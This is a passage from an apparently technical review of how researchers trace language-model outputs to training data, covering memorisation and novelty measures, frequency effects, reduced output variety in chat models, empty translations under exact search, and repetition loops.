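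The first study of this kind was *How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?* by McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), which introduced a set of analyses called RAVEN. The models it tested were small and had trained on at most 40 gigabytes of text. According to Merrill and colleagues' summary, only 2–3% of the two-token sequences in the generated text were absent from the training data, compared with 6% in human text. For longer sequences, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

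Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens. Each model wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens without a prompt. For the human baseline, Merrill and colleagues used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile's cutoff date. They could not use the part of the Pile held out from training, because a quarter of its documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data and 2.4% occurred there in full.

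| Length of run | New in Pythia-12B's text | New in later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia's text was slightly more novel than the human text for runs of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones, the opposite of the RAVEN result. Merrill and colleagues suggest that larger models and training corpora may explain the change. Some of the gap in the table may also come from a difference in genre between Pythia's text and the human text. Many of Pythia's copied passages were software licences and standard lines of code, including 64 tokens of a licence notice that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Reddit posts and scientific papers contain little of this, but a human programmer's files would contain a lot.

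Larger models copied more. At each token, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurred in the corpus. The average length rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for the later human text. Prompting the largest model with the first 100 tokens of a training document raised its average to 7.6. The median did not change, so the prompts mainly lengthened the longest copied passages.

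The decoding method made an even bigger difference. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the share of new ten-token runs from 93% to 71%. Beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable, had the most extreme effect. With eight candidates, almost nothing was new, even among runs of 100 tokens. But this result comes from a single text, because there was no prompt and no randomness to vary the output, and that text happened to include a 408-token passage from the training data. When Merrill and colleagues added prompts, the effect was much weaker. Liu, Min and colleagues also found longer matches under greedy decoding than under random sampling, and slightly longer ones for larger models.

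The Pythia models are old and were never post-trained, so these percentages may not hold for a current chat model. More recent work has also questioned what novelty measures. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,618 judgements from expert writers on expressions in human and generated text. Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to count as creative, but about 91% of those in the top quarter for novelty did not. In text from open models, expressions with higher novelty also tended to fit their context less well, so a sequence of words can be new simply because it is awkward.

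### Confident text with no match

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested the common assumption that a model is most confident when it is reciting. They took short passages from Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics, and had a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters continue each passage five times, for a total of 800 continuations. They then picked out sequences in which every token had a probability of at least 90%. Such sequences have low perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They split these sequences into overlapping six-token windows and searched the Pile for each one.

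Only 41% of the 4,701 windows had a match. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs, where long drug names and stock medical phrases recur across many papers. The share barely changed with temperature. For genetics, it stayed between 31% and 36% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 0.7.

Several things could make a model confident about words that are not in its corpus. About a fifth of the windows repeated part of the prompt, and a phrase from a few lines earlier is easy to predict even if it is not in the corpus. Grammar can also leave little choice about the next word. The windows overlap, so they are not independent. An unmatched sequence of 13 tokens, which is about the average length, produces eight windows and can therefore be counted eight times.

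Some of the unmatched windows may be in the Pile, because Pythia and the infini-gram index divide words into tokens differently, and a window can end partway through a word. Suppose Pythia divides "decryption" into "dec" and "ryption", and the window ends after "dec". If the index divides the word into "decrypt" and "ion", a search for the token "dec" will miss it. The true share of unmatched windows is therefore probably lower than 59%. Wuhrmann and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation and recommend using the same tokeniser for the model and the index, but they do not estimate how much the mismatch affects the figure.

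### When a match is due to chance

A phrase can also match the corpus without any copying. To estimate how often this should happen, we need to know how predictable the phrase is. A token carries 3 bits of information if its probability, given the tokens before it, is 1 in 8, and 5 bits if its probability is 1 in 32. If a phrase has *n* tokens with an average of *b* bits each, and the corpus has *N* tokens, the expected number of occurrences is roughly

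*N* × 2<sup>−*nb*</sup>

A ten-token phrase at 3 bits per token has a probability of 2<sup>−30</sup>, or about one in a billion, so it should occur about 3,700 times in a corpus of 4 trillion tokens. Finding it there is almost no evidence of whether the model copied it, and even less evidence of which document it came from. At 5 bits per token, the expected number drops to about 0.004, so a match is much more surprising. A phrase should occur about once if it has 14 tokens at 3 bits each, or 8 or 9 tokens at 5 bits each.

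Chance matches add up over a long answer, even when each one is unlikely. An answer of 458 tokens contains 449 overlapping runs of ten tokens. If every run carried 5 bits per token, we would still expect between one and two chance matches. A user who sees one ten-token highlight in an answer this long therefore has little reason to suspect copying. The same reasoning applied to testing thousands of phrases for overuse.

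By this formula, matches on short windows are even weaker evidence of memorisation. A six-token phrase at 5 bits per token should occur about 310 times in the Pile, and the expected number falls below one only if the phrase carries more than 6 bits per token. Wuhrmann and colleagues label windows with one to four matches "memorization", but a low count alone does not show that the model memorised the text.

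The formula assumes that the corpus consists of independent draws of text, but people quote each other and websites copy entire pages. A licence notice occurs tens of thousands of times even though its expected count is practically zero. Merrill and colleagues used this kind of discrepancy to identify duplicates. They assumed that 90% of tokens carry at least 1.8 bits, and calculated that nearly all runs of 23 or more tokens in fresh text should then be new. A much smaller share were new in the held-out part of the Pile, which is strong evidence that it contained copies of training documents.

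Human text newer than the corpus provides a check that does not depend on the formula. About 2% of the ten-token runs in the later Reddit posts and papers occurred in the Pile, compared with 7% of those in Pythia-12B's output. If the two kinds of text were otherwise comparable, ordinary overlap and quotation would account for about two in seven of Pythia's matches.

### Why a search can miss the source

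An exact search misses a source as soon as the wording changes. If a model changes every tenth word of a passage, no run of ten words survives. Code is especially prone to this because programmers and models rename variables to suit the program. Renaming one variable that appears on every line can break up all the long matches, even if the program is otherwise identical. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exact copies, copies with new names, copies with added or deleted lines, and different code that does the same job. Exact search works reliably only for exact copies.

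Formatting differences, such as an added comma, a different kind of quotation mark or a moved line break, can also interrupt a match. The byte index that Xu and colleagues built avoids mismatches between tokenisers, but it stores commas like any other character, so an added comma still interrupts a match.

A model can also learn something in one language and write it in another. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) provides some evidence that a translation can train a model in much the same way as the original. The paper measured how training on each of 1,000 web documents, and on translated and lightly altered versions of them, would adjust a model's weights. In more capable models, the adjustments for a document and its altered version were more alike, compared with those for unrelated documents. A French source could therefore contribute to an English sentence that appears nowhere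 in the corpus.

The source may also lie in a part of the training data that nobody searched. OLMoTrace is unusual in covering every published stage, but the published data leaves out the solutions that the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Matches in post-training data are also harder to interpret, since a phrase might come from a rejected answer or an instruction, neither of which the model learns to write.

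Matching can also find every part of a text without explaining where the text came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining models, makes this point about translation, poetry and reasoning. A search may find separate lines of a poem in the corpus but not show how the model put them together. Conversely, a model can complete a text word for word even though the text was not in its training data.

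### Searching by meaning

Searching for similar text instead of identical text can find reworded sources. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) combines a suffix array with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. To search for "olympics gold medal", the program lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It extends each one with words similar to "gold", drops the combinations that never occur, and then does the same with "medal". Most combinations never occur, so the list stays short enough to search. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The program also allows for added and missing words.

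Yoneda and colleagues tested the program on 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks to see which had leaked into a training corpus. Exact search flagged 338 of them, and the looser search flagged another 36. The researchers read these 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks and 7 to be false alarms. Of the 29, 18 had small changes such as added commas, and 11 had different numbers. For example, one benchmark question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11, and the corpus contains the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. The test did not measure how many reworded questions the program missed.

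The search will miss some matches because it compares text word by word and cannot match "U.S." with "United States". It can also treat important differences as small ones. In a search for "olympics gold medalist", it rated "olympics silver medalist" as more similar than "olympic gold medallist", which means the same thing as the query.

Other tools convert a whole passage into one vector, called an embedding, and look for the training documents with the closest vectors. This can find a paraphrase that shares hardly any words with the original. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that does this for OLMo's pretraining corpus. The tool embeds the user's prompt, not the model's answer, so the documents it finds relate to the question and may have little to do with the wording of the answer.

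A search of this kind always returns the closest document, even if it isn't a real match. The user has to choose a similarity cutoff, and there is no natural one. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched about 250 gigabytes of training data for reworded benchmark questions and found that the probability that a pair was a real duplicate rose fairly steadily with the similarity score. Real duplicates were also rare, with only a few on average for each programming problem. When real matches are this rare, even a search that is usually right about each pair can return more false matches than real ones.

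A second, more detailed comparison of the best candidates can reduce these errors. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measured the novelty of text from the SmolLM models this way, using their public pretraining corpora. It retrieved the 100 corpus chunks closest to each piece of generated text, then compared them with that text token by token.

Gurioli and colleagues use a similar method for code, retrieving 100 candidates by vector search and then comparing short character sequences. They tested it on fragments from a collection of 100,000 code snippets, after randomly renaming some of the variables. For fragments of 30 tokens, it ranked the correct snippet about as well as a standard plagiarism detector, and for fragments of 60 tokens or more it did up to 5.4% better. Scoring these results required knowing which snippet each fragment came from, which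 is not known for code that a model has written.

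## Comparing how often a pattern occurs in the data and in the output

Comparing frequencies in the corpus and the output can show whether a model uses a metaphor such as "time is a river" more often than people do. A search of the corpus alone might find the phrase, but it would not show this difference. The comparison can also reveal patterns that are common in the corpus but missing from the output.

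### Measuring the difference

The most precise comparison looks at one token at a time. A researcher takes a run of tokens, called the context, finds every place where it occurs in the corpus, and counts the tokens that come next. The shares of these tokens make up the context's empirical next-token distribution:

*p*(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

Suppose a context occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and only three tokens ever follow it.

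| Next token | Share in the data | Model's probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

The total variation distance between two distributions *p* and *q* is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

*d* = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

Here the distance is half the sum of 0.25, 0.18 and 0.07, which is 0.25. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. A distance of 0.25 means that a quarter of the probability is on different tokens. All of it has moved to A, so the model exaggerates the most common continuation and suppresses the other two. The distance alone does not show this, because probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 would also be 0.25 away from the data but would favour the less common tokens.

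Pretraining pushes a model towards these shares. Each time the context occurs, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Over the 1,000 occurrences, the average penalty is lowest when the probabilities are exactly 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A model flexible enough to fit any data would therefore reproduce the shares for every context in the corpus. But there are no shares for a context that is not in the corpus, so a useful model has to do more than reproduce them.

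The counts are also unreliable for rare contexts. If a context occurs only once, the token that followed it gets a probability of 1. With 1,000 occurrences, chance typically shifts a share of 0.60 by only about 0.015, so chance doesn't explain the gap in the example.

### How closely models match the counts

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured this distance for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using infini-gram to count contexts in the Pile. Nearly all the contexts in a random sample of training text would be long strings that occur only once, so Izzo sampled separately from groups of contexts with different lengths (1 to 64 tokens) and frequencies (a few occurrences to more than a million). The sample contained 83,963 contexts.

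For 20% of them, the model's probabilities matched the data almost perfectly, with a distance of at most 0.0056. This is not the share one would find in ordinary text, because the sample deliberately includes many frequent strings. The remaining contexts ranged from close matches to almost complete disagreement, even at the end of training. Larger models and longer training generally brought the model closer to the data, but the average hides these differences between contexts. Three examples from the largest model show where they come from:

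| Context | Occurrences in the Pile | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| `ref-type="supplementary-` | 6,402,143 | 0.00 |
| `@Expose private String` | 14,151 | 0.79 |
| "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" | 1 | 1.00 |

The markup in the top row is a template that almost always continues the same way, so the model learned it exactly. Most of the best matches are of this kind. The sentence in the bottom row has only one recorded continuation, but many others would be natural. The model spreads its probability over them, and the distance is large because the count is too small. Among the tenth of contexts with the largest distances, the median number of occurrences was 2, so many of the worst mismatches are due more to low counts than to the model.

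The line of Java code in the middle row is harder to explain. A variable name comes next, and the data contain many different names, with a spread equivalent to about 310 equally likely tokens. With that spread and 14,151 occurrences, chance alone would produce a distance of only about 0.06. Izzo found the same problem in other contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences. The more varied the continuations were in the data, the worse the 12-billion-parameter model matched them (the Spearman correlation was +0.81, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely). The match was better for longer contexts. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) had found a similar weakness in artificial languages, where Transformers did worse than simple counting if the probabilities of the next symbol were arbitrary.

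In Izzo's examples of this kind, the model's probabilities were more spread out than the data. The model gave too much probability to tokens that rarely or never follow the context, rather than to the most common continuation, as happened in the invented example.

Izzo tested several possible reasons for the mismatches. One was that training cuts the corpus into blocks of about 2,000 tokens, and the model learns to predict only from the text since the start of a block. The model matched counts from the whole corpus better than counts taken only at the starts of blocks, partly because the block-start counts are based on about 2,000 times fewer occurrences. Moving the starting point by 1 token or by 1,024 made almost no difference, so the model had learned to treat a phrase much the same wherever it occurred.

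The model's final layer could also be too restrictive, because it computes the probabilities of all tokens from a much smaller set of numbers. Izzo fitted a bare version of this layer directly to the sampled distributions, and it matched them much better than any of the trained models did. The restriction therefore doesn't account for most of the mismatch, although the real models had to fit far more contexts than the 84,000 in this test.

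Randomness in training matters mainly for small models. Izzo compared models trained on the same corpus in different orders and from different starting weights. At 70 million parameters, two such models differed more from each other, on average, than from the data. At the two larger sizes in this comparison, they differed more from the data than from each other, so most of their mismatch with the data was systematic.

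These results cover only base models, measured one token at a time in contexts that occur in the training data. A small difference at each token could add up to a large difference in a long answer, or later tokens could compensate for it. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models also started training with incorrectly set weights, which makes it risky to infer from them how the results change with model size.

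An earlier study, *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), extended the comparison to new text. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and tested it on stories left out of training. The exact context was often missing from the training data, so Nguyen used rules that keep some of the last seven tokens, drop others, and let any token stand in for the rest. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows those three words, another what follows "the dog", and another what follows "the", then any word, then "dog".

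For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's. The rule and the model then had the same most probable token in 78% of cases, or 79% with a different distance measure. In a similar experiment on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. But Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the model's prediction, and with 378 rules available, one will often fit. A fixed procedure that always used the longest recent context found in the data agreed with the model only 57% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because the method doesn't predict which rule will fit. However, predictions that varied little across five training runs tended to be close to some rule, even when the context was rare.

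### Predicting errors from frequency

If a model favours text that was common in its training data, it should make more mistakes when the right answer is unusual text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks with exactly one correct answer, so the answer's probability ought not to matter. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

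Task frequency also affected accuracy. A shift of 13 letters is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, although both are equally easy to undo. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but wrong. Similarly, it could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31. Unusual input also lowered accuracy, though usually by less than unusual output. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift of 13, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones.

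Nobody outside OpenAI could count these patterns in GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues estimated their frequency from other web text. These estimates are good enough to compare shifts of 13 and 12, whose frequencies differ enormously, but would be less reliable for two tasks of similar frequency.

OpenAI then trained o1 to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, which might have removed the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on the preview version. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The effect of task frequency was weaker. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones, but many of its scores were close to 100%, which left little room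 for a difference. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, a difference between the tasks that accuracy could not show. The o1 preview dates from 2024, so these scores are not reliable estimates for newer reasoning models. The method still applies to those models if the tasks are hard enough to cause errors or the developers publish the number of reasoning tokens.

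### When a common pattern is missing from the output

If a pattern is common in the corpus but missing from the output, the sample may be too small. Suppose a model uses a certain metaphor in 1% of its answers. About 60% of samples of 50 answers will not contain it. If a researcher collects 50 answers without finding the metaphor, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Once the sample is large enough, the researcher can change the prompt, either by asking for the pattern directly or by giving the model the beginning of a text that would normally contain it. A clear success shows that the model can produce the pattern, as long as the prompt did not supply it. Failure is weaker evidence, because a different prompt might have worked. If the weights are public, the researcher can also take a human text that contains the pattern and compute the probability the model gives it. This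 can detect a pattern that is too rare to appear in any practical sample.

Comparing a model's base and post-trained versions helps to show whether post-training suppressed the pattern. If the base version produces it under comparable prompts and the post-trained version does not, post-training probably suppressed it. If neither produces it, the model may not have learned it, or the prompts may not elicit it. A researcher could also fine-tune the model, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proposes for output that varies too little or too much. But if the pattern appears after fine-tuning on examples of it, the model may have learned it from those examples.

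A model can also describe a pattern that its own answers do not follow. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was supposed to answer 5 in 70% of cases and 4 in 30%. It answered 5 in all 200 calls, a total variation distance of 0.30 from the target. Across six targets that required varied answers, the most common answer accounted for an average of 98.7% of calls.

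In the same paper, the model answered survey questions as people of various backgrounds. For 57 of 100 combinations of question and persona, it gave the same answer 50 times out of 50. This may be realistic if a persona represents one person, but if it represents everyone with that background, the answers leave out the disagreement within the group.

### Reduced variety in chat models

A model can learn variety from its training data and still not show it in its output. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the most widely discussed evidence, from a study of more than 70 models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They then measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's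 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for the models they examined in detail. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto word for word.

The sampling method accounts for some of the repetition. In the main test, each token was drawn only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, which removes rare continuations. Min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, made extreme repetition less common, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is pretraining data, post-training, or models learning from each other's output.

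In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these similarities are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be much closer. In the original data, pairs that answered the same request with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but less than the raw figures suggest.

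The two papers also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, and many other comparisons appeared less often. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers are therefore more concentrated on one metaphor than the two groups suggest, though other metaphors still appear.

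We cannot say whether the models exaggerate the river metaphor without knowing how often people choose it. The metaphor is ancient and very common in human writing, so a high share in the output could match the data. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online in a small pilot, but suspected that most submissions came from language models. For a fully open model, a researcher could at least count the metaphors for time in the training corpus, although most will not be answers to a request for a metaphor.

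### Why post-training might reduce variety

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that human preferences are partly responsible. If people prefer familiar text, preference training will reward it even when an unusual answer is just as good. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a preference dataset, using only pairs whose two answers had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. Part of this preference may be justified, however, since predictable text may also be clearer.

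Their calculation shows how a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters give a bonus of *α* times the logarithm of a text's probability under the base model, and *β* is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model. Among answers of equal quality, the best strategy for the trained model is then

*p*(after training) ∝ *p*(base)<sup>*γ*</sup>, with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

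If *α* equals *β*, then *γ* is 2. Three equally good answers with base probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 then end up with probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A weaker penalty makes *γ* larger and the most common answer even more dominant. So a model can start with the right frequencies and learn to exaggerate the most common pattern, even if each preference pair is reasonable on its own.

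This derivation assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum and does not show how much of the observed loss of variety comes from preferences. Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce it before preference training begins. *PRISM* (2026), citing work by Karouzos and colleagues, attributes the loss to post-training data and the model's weights as well as to decoding.

### Restoring some of the variety by prompting

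Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require changing the model's weights. When they asked a model for a joke about coffee five times, it said each time that the coffee filed a police report because "it got mugged". When they instead asked for a list of five jokes with the probability of each, they got five different jokes. The most typical answer to a request for one joke is a particular joke, but a typical list of jokes contains different ones.

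*Verbalized Sampling* reports tests of this method on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a direct request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Although a user who asks for only one joke will still usually get the same one, these results are good evidence that post-training leaves much of the variety in the model but makes it harder to bring out.

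Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 50 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers after the plain request and 68.6% after the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 88.6% and 79.2%. With up to 1,000 answers, the difference nearly disappeared. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from requesting a list. It does not contradict the results on creative writing, because listing possible answers is a different task from writing stories.

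Rewording a request for a single answer can also make the answers somewhat more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, on 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective alternative, which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, nearly tripled the number of independent directions in which the embeddings varied, from 43.7 to 120.2. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%.

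The number of different ideas hardly changed, however. Adjusted for how common each idea was, it rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The rewordings also raised the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify from 20% to about 40%, so the count may have missed some new ideas. But the embeddings would also have spread out if the models had mostly found new words for the same comparisons.

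## Patterns with no visible source, and patterns whose source looks different

When a search of the training data finds nothing that resembles a pattern in the model's output, the data may have played no part in the pattern, or the text that caused it may look different from it. More searching rarely shows which explanation is right. Researchers have learned more by changing something, usually the decoding method or the training data, and checking whether the pattern changes too.

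### Translations of zero length

The zero-length translation mentioned earlier shows how such an investigation can go. Translation programs normally use beam search, which keeps only a few candidates at a time and can miss the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that always finds it. The probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every added token lowers it. The search can therefore drop a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete one found so far.

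They ran the exact search on 2,169 English news sentences with a model that translates into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, which means the model gave its highest score to ending the text before the first word. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, it was almost always empty. Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation, although it missed the most probable one for 57.7% of the sentences. These misses improved its score on BLEU, the usual measure of overlap with a human translation, which was 30.3 compared with 2.1 for the exact search.

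Translation models can produce empty outputs even when their training data contains no empty translations. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) trained models on such data. With a very wide beam of 512 candidates, about half of the translations between German and English were still empty. The paper identifies two causes in how the models were built and trained.

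One cause is label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to give the correct token a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 and to spread the rest over all other tokens. This lowers a translation's log probability a little at every token, so the reduction adds up in long translations. In their example, a correct 20-word English translation has a log probability of about −8.0 without smoothing, which is higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing, the correct translation drops to about −10.2, below the empty one's −9.41.

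The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same end marker. The model has to give this marker a high probability at the end of every sentence, and some of that probability carries over to positions where the marker never occurs. Although no training sentence ended before its first word, the marker's log probability there was −9.41, far above the −17.67 of the least probable word. When Shi and colleagues used a different end marker for each sentence length, the log probability of the empty translation from German to English fell to about −30.7, and the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

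The training data also played a part, but searching it for empty translations would not reveal the cause. Only 1% of translations from Chinese to Japanese were empty, and translation length is easier to predict for that language pair. Shi and colleagues therefore removed English–German pairs with unusual lengths from the corpus and trained new models, this time without label smoothing. Keeping the most common 75% of lengths reduced the share of empty translations from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping the most common 50% reduced it to 1%. The trimmed corpora were also smaller, but the result suggests that varied sentence lengths in the data contribute to empty translations.

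### The most probable text can be a rare one

A translation model can give an empty translation the highest probability and still rarely produce one when sampled at random. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) used models for three language pairs, in both directions, and drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence held out from training. The empty translation appeared at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of these sentences, depending on the direction, and in those cases it appeared on average 1.2 times in 1,000. The random samples also matched the lengths and word frequencies of human translations better than beam search output did. Eikema and Aziz conclude that at least part of the fault lies in searching for the single most probable text (the mode) rather than in the model.

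Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, go further and argue that even a perfectly trained model can have an empty mode. Suppose that one in 1,000 training targets is empty because of some error in collecting the data. Suppose also that a sentence offers 20 points where a translator can choose between two equally good wordings, which gives 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, good translations. A perfect model spreads the remaining probability evenly over them, so each one gets

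0.999 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.00000095

The empty translation has a probability of 0.001, about 1,050 times that of any other single answer. But a program that samples from the model will return it only once in 1,000 times and will otherwise return a good translation.

The arithmetic also explains why long sentences are affected most. With nine such choices instead of 20, there are 512 good translations, each with a probability of about 0.002, which makes each more probable than the empty one. With 20 choices, the empty translation would be slightly more probable than any single good one even if only one training target in a million were empty. It would stay less probable than the good translations only if its probability fell sharply with every extra choice, and in practice it does not. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that in a Chinese–English model, the average probability of an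 empty translation fell only from about 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000 as the sentences got longer.

Yoshida and colleagues found the same effect in LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023. An empty answer was the model's most probable output for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. In two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the share was 16% and 7.7%.

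Contamination cannot explain the results of Shi and colleagues, since their data contained no empty translations. But the two accounts are compatible. Noise in the data or the shared end marker can give the empty translation a tiny probability, which is enough to make it the mode when the remaining probability is spread over many good alternatives.

Whether this counts as a behaviour of the model, in the sense defined earlier, depends on the decoding method. The prediction "returns an empty translation for most long sentences" is accurate for exact search but wrong for beam search with ten candidates and for random sampling. Generating the text again with a different decoding method is therefore a useful check before looking for the source of an odd pattern.

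### Repetition loops

Under greedy decoding, older models often repeat the same sentence again and again. Encyclopedias contain few such passages, so the loops have no obvious source in the training data. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue that the loops come from the ordinary repetition in human writing. An article about generals, for instance, may naturally use the phrase "generals wore" twice.

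They measured repetition as the share of word pairs in a text that repeat an earlier pair:

repetition = 1 − (number of different word pairs / total number of word pairs)

In one study, researchers sorted the text in each of five datasets by how repetitive it was, divided each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold. This is only a correlation, because the more repetitive texts may also differ in subject or style.

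Their second experiment is more convincing. A Transformer uses a component called attention to draw on earlier words when predicting the next one. During training, Li and colleagues randomly hid repeated phrases from attention, so that the model could not use an earlier occurrence to predict a later one. For comparison, they trained another model with the same number of random words hidden. The table shows the results for models trained on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is measured on real text, and lower is better.

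| Training | Repeated word pairs in the output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | – |

Hiding words at random helped a little, while hiding repeated phrases removed most of the excess repetition. The model therefore seems to learn from normal text that a phrase that has appeared once is likely to appear again. Under greedy decoding, each repetition makes the next one more probable, so the text gets stuck in a loop. But the experiment left the repetition in the corpus and only stopped the model from using it. This may have weakened the model's general ability to copy from context, which the higher perplexity shows was useful.

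Li and colleagues also found that repetition in the OPT family fell steeply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, so size alone did not solve the problem. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition reduced the share of repeated pairs from 47.8% to 15.1%, while fine-tuning it on a more repetitive set raised it to 54.1%. The two sets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence. All of these models are from 2023 or earlier, and all the results are for greedy decoding.

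The label "idiosyncratic" is therefore often provisional. Loops look idiosyncratic if researchers search the training data for looping text, but not if they count ordinary repetition. The label fits empty translations better because the shared end marker is part of the model's design, but even these became rare when sentence lengths in the data were more predictable. The label is better supported if the pattern persists after researchers change the data features likely to cause it and retrain the model.

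### The alleged vocabulary of DALL-E 2

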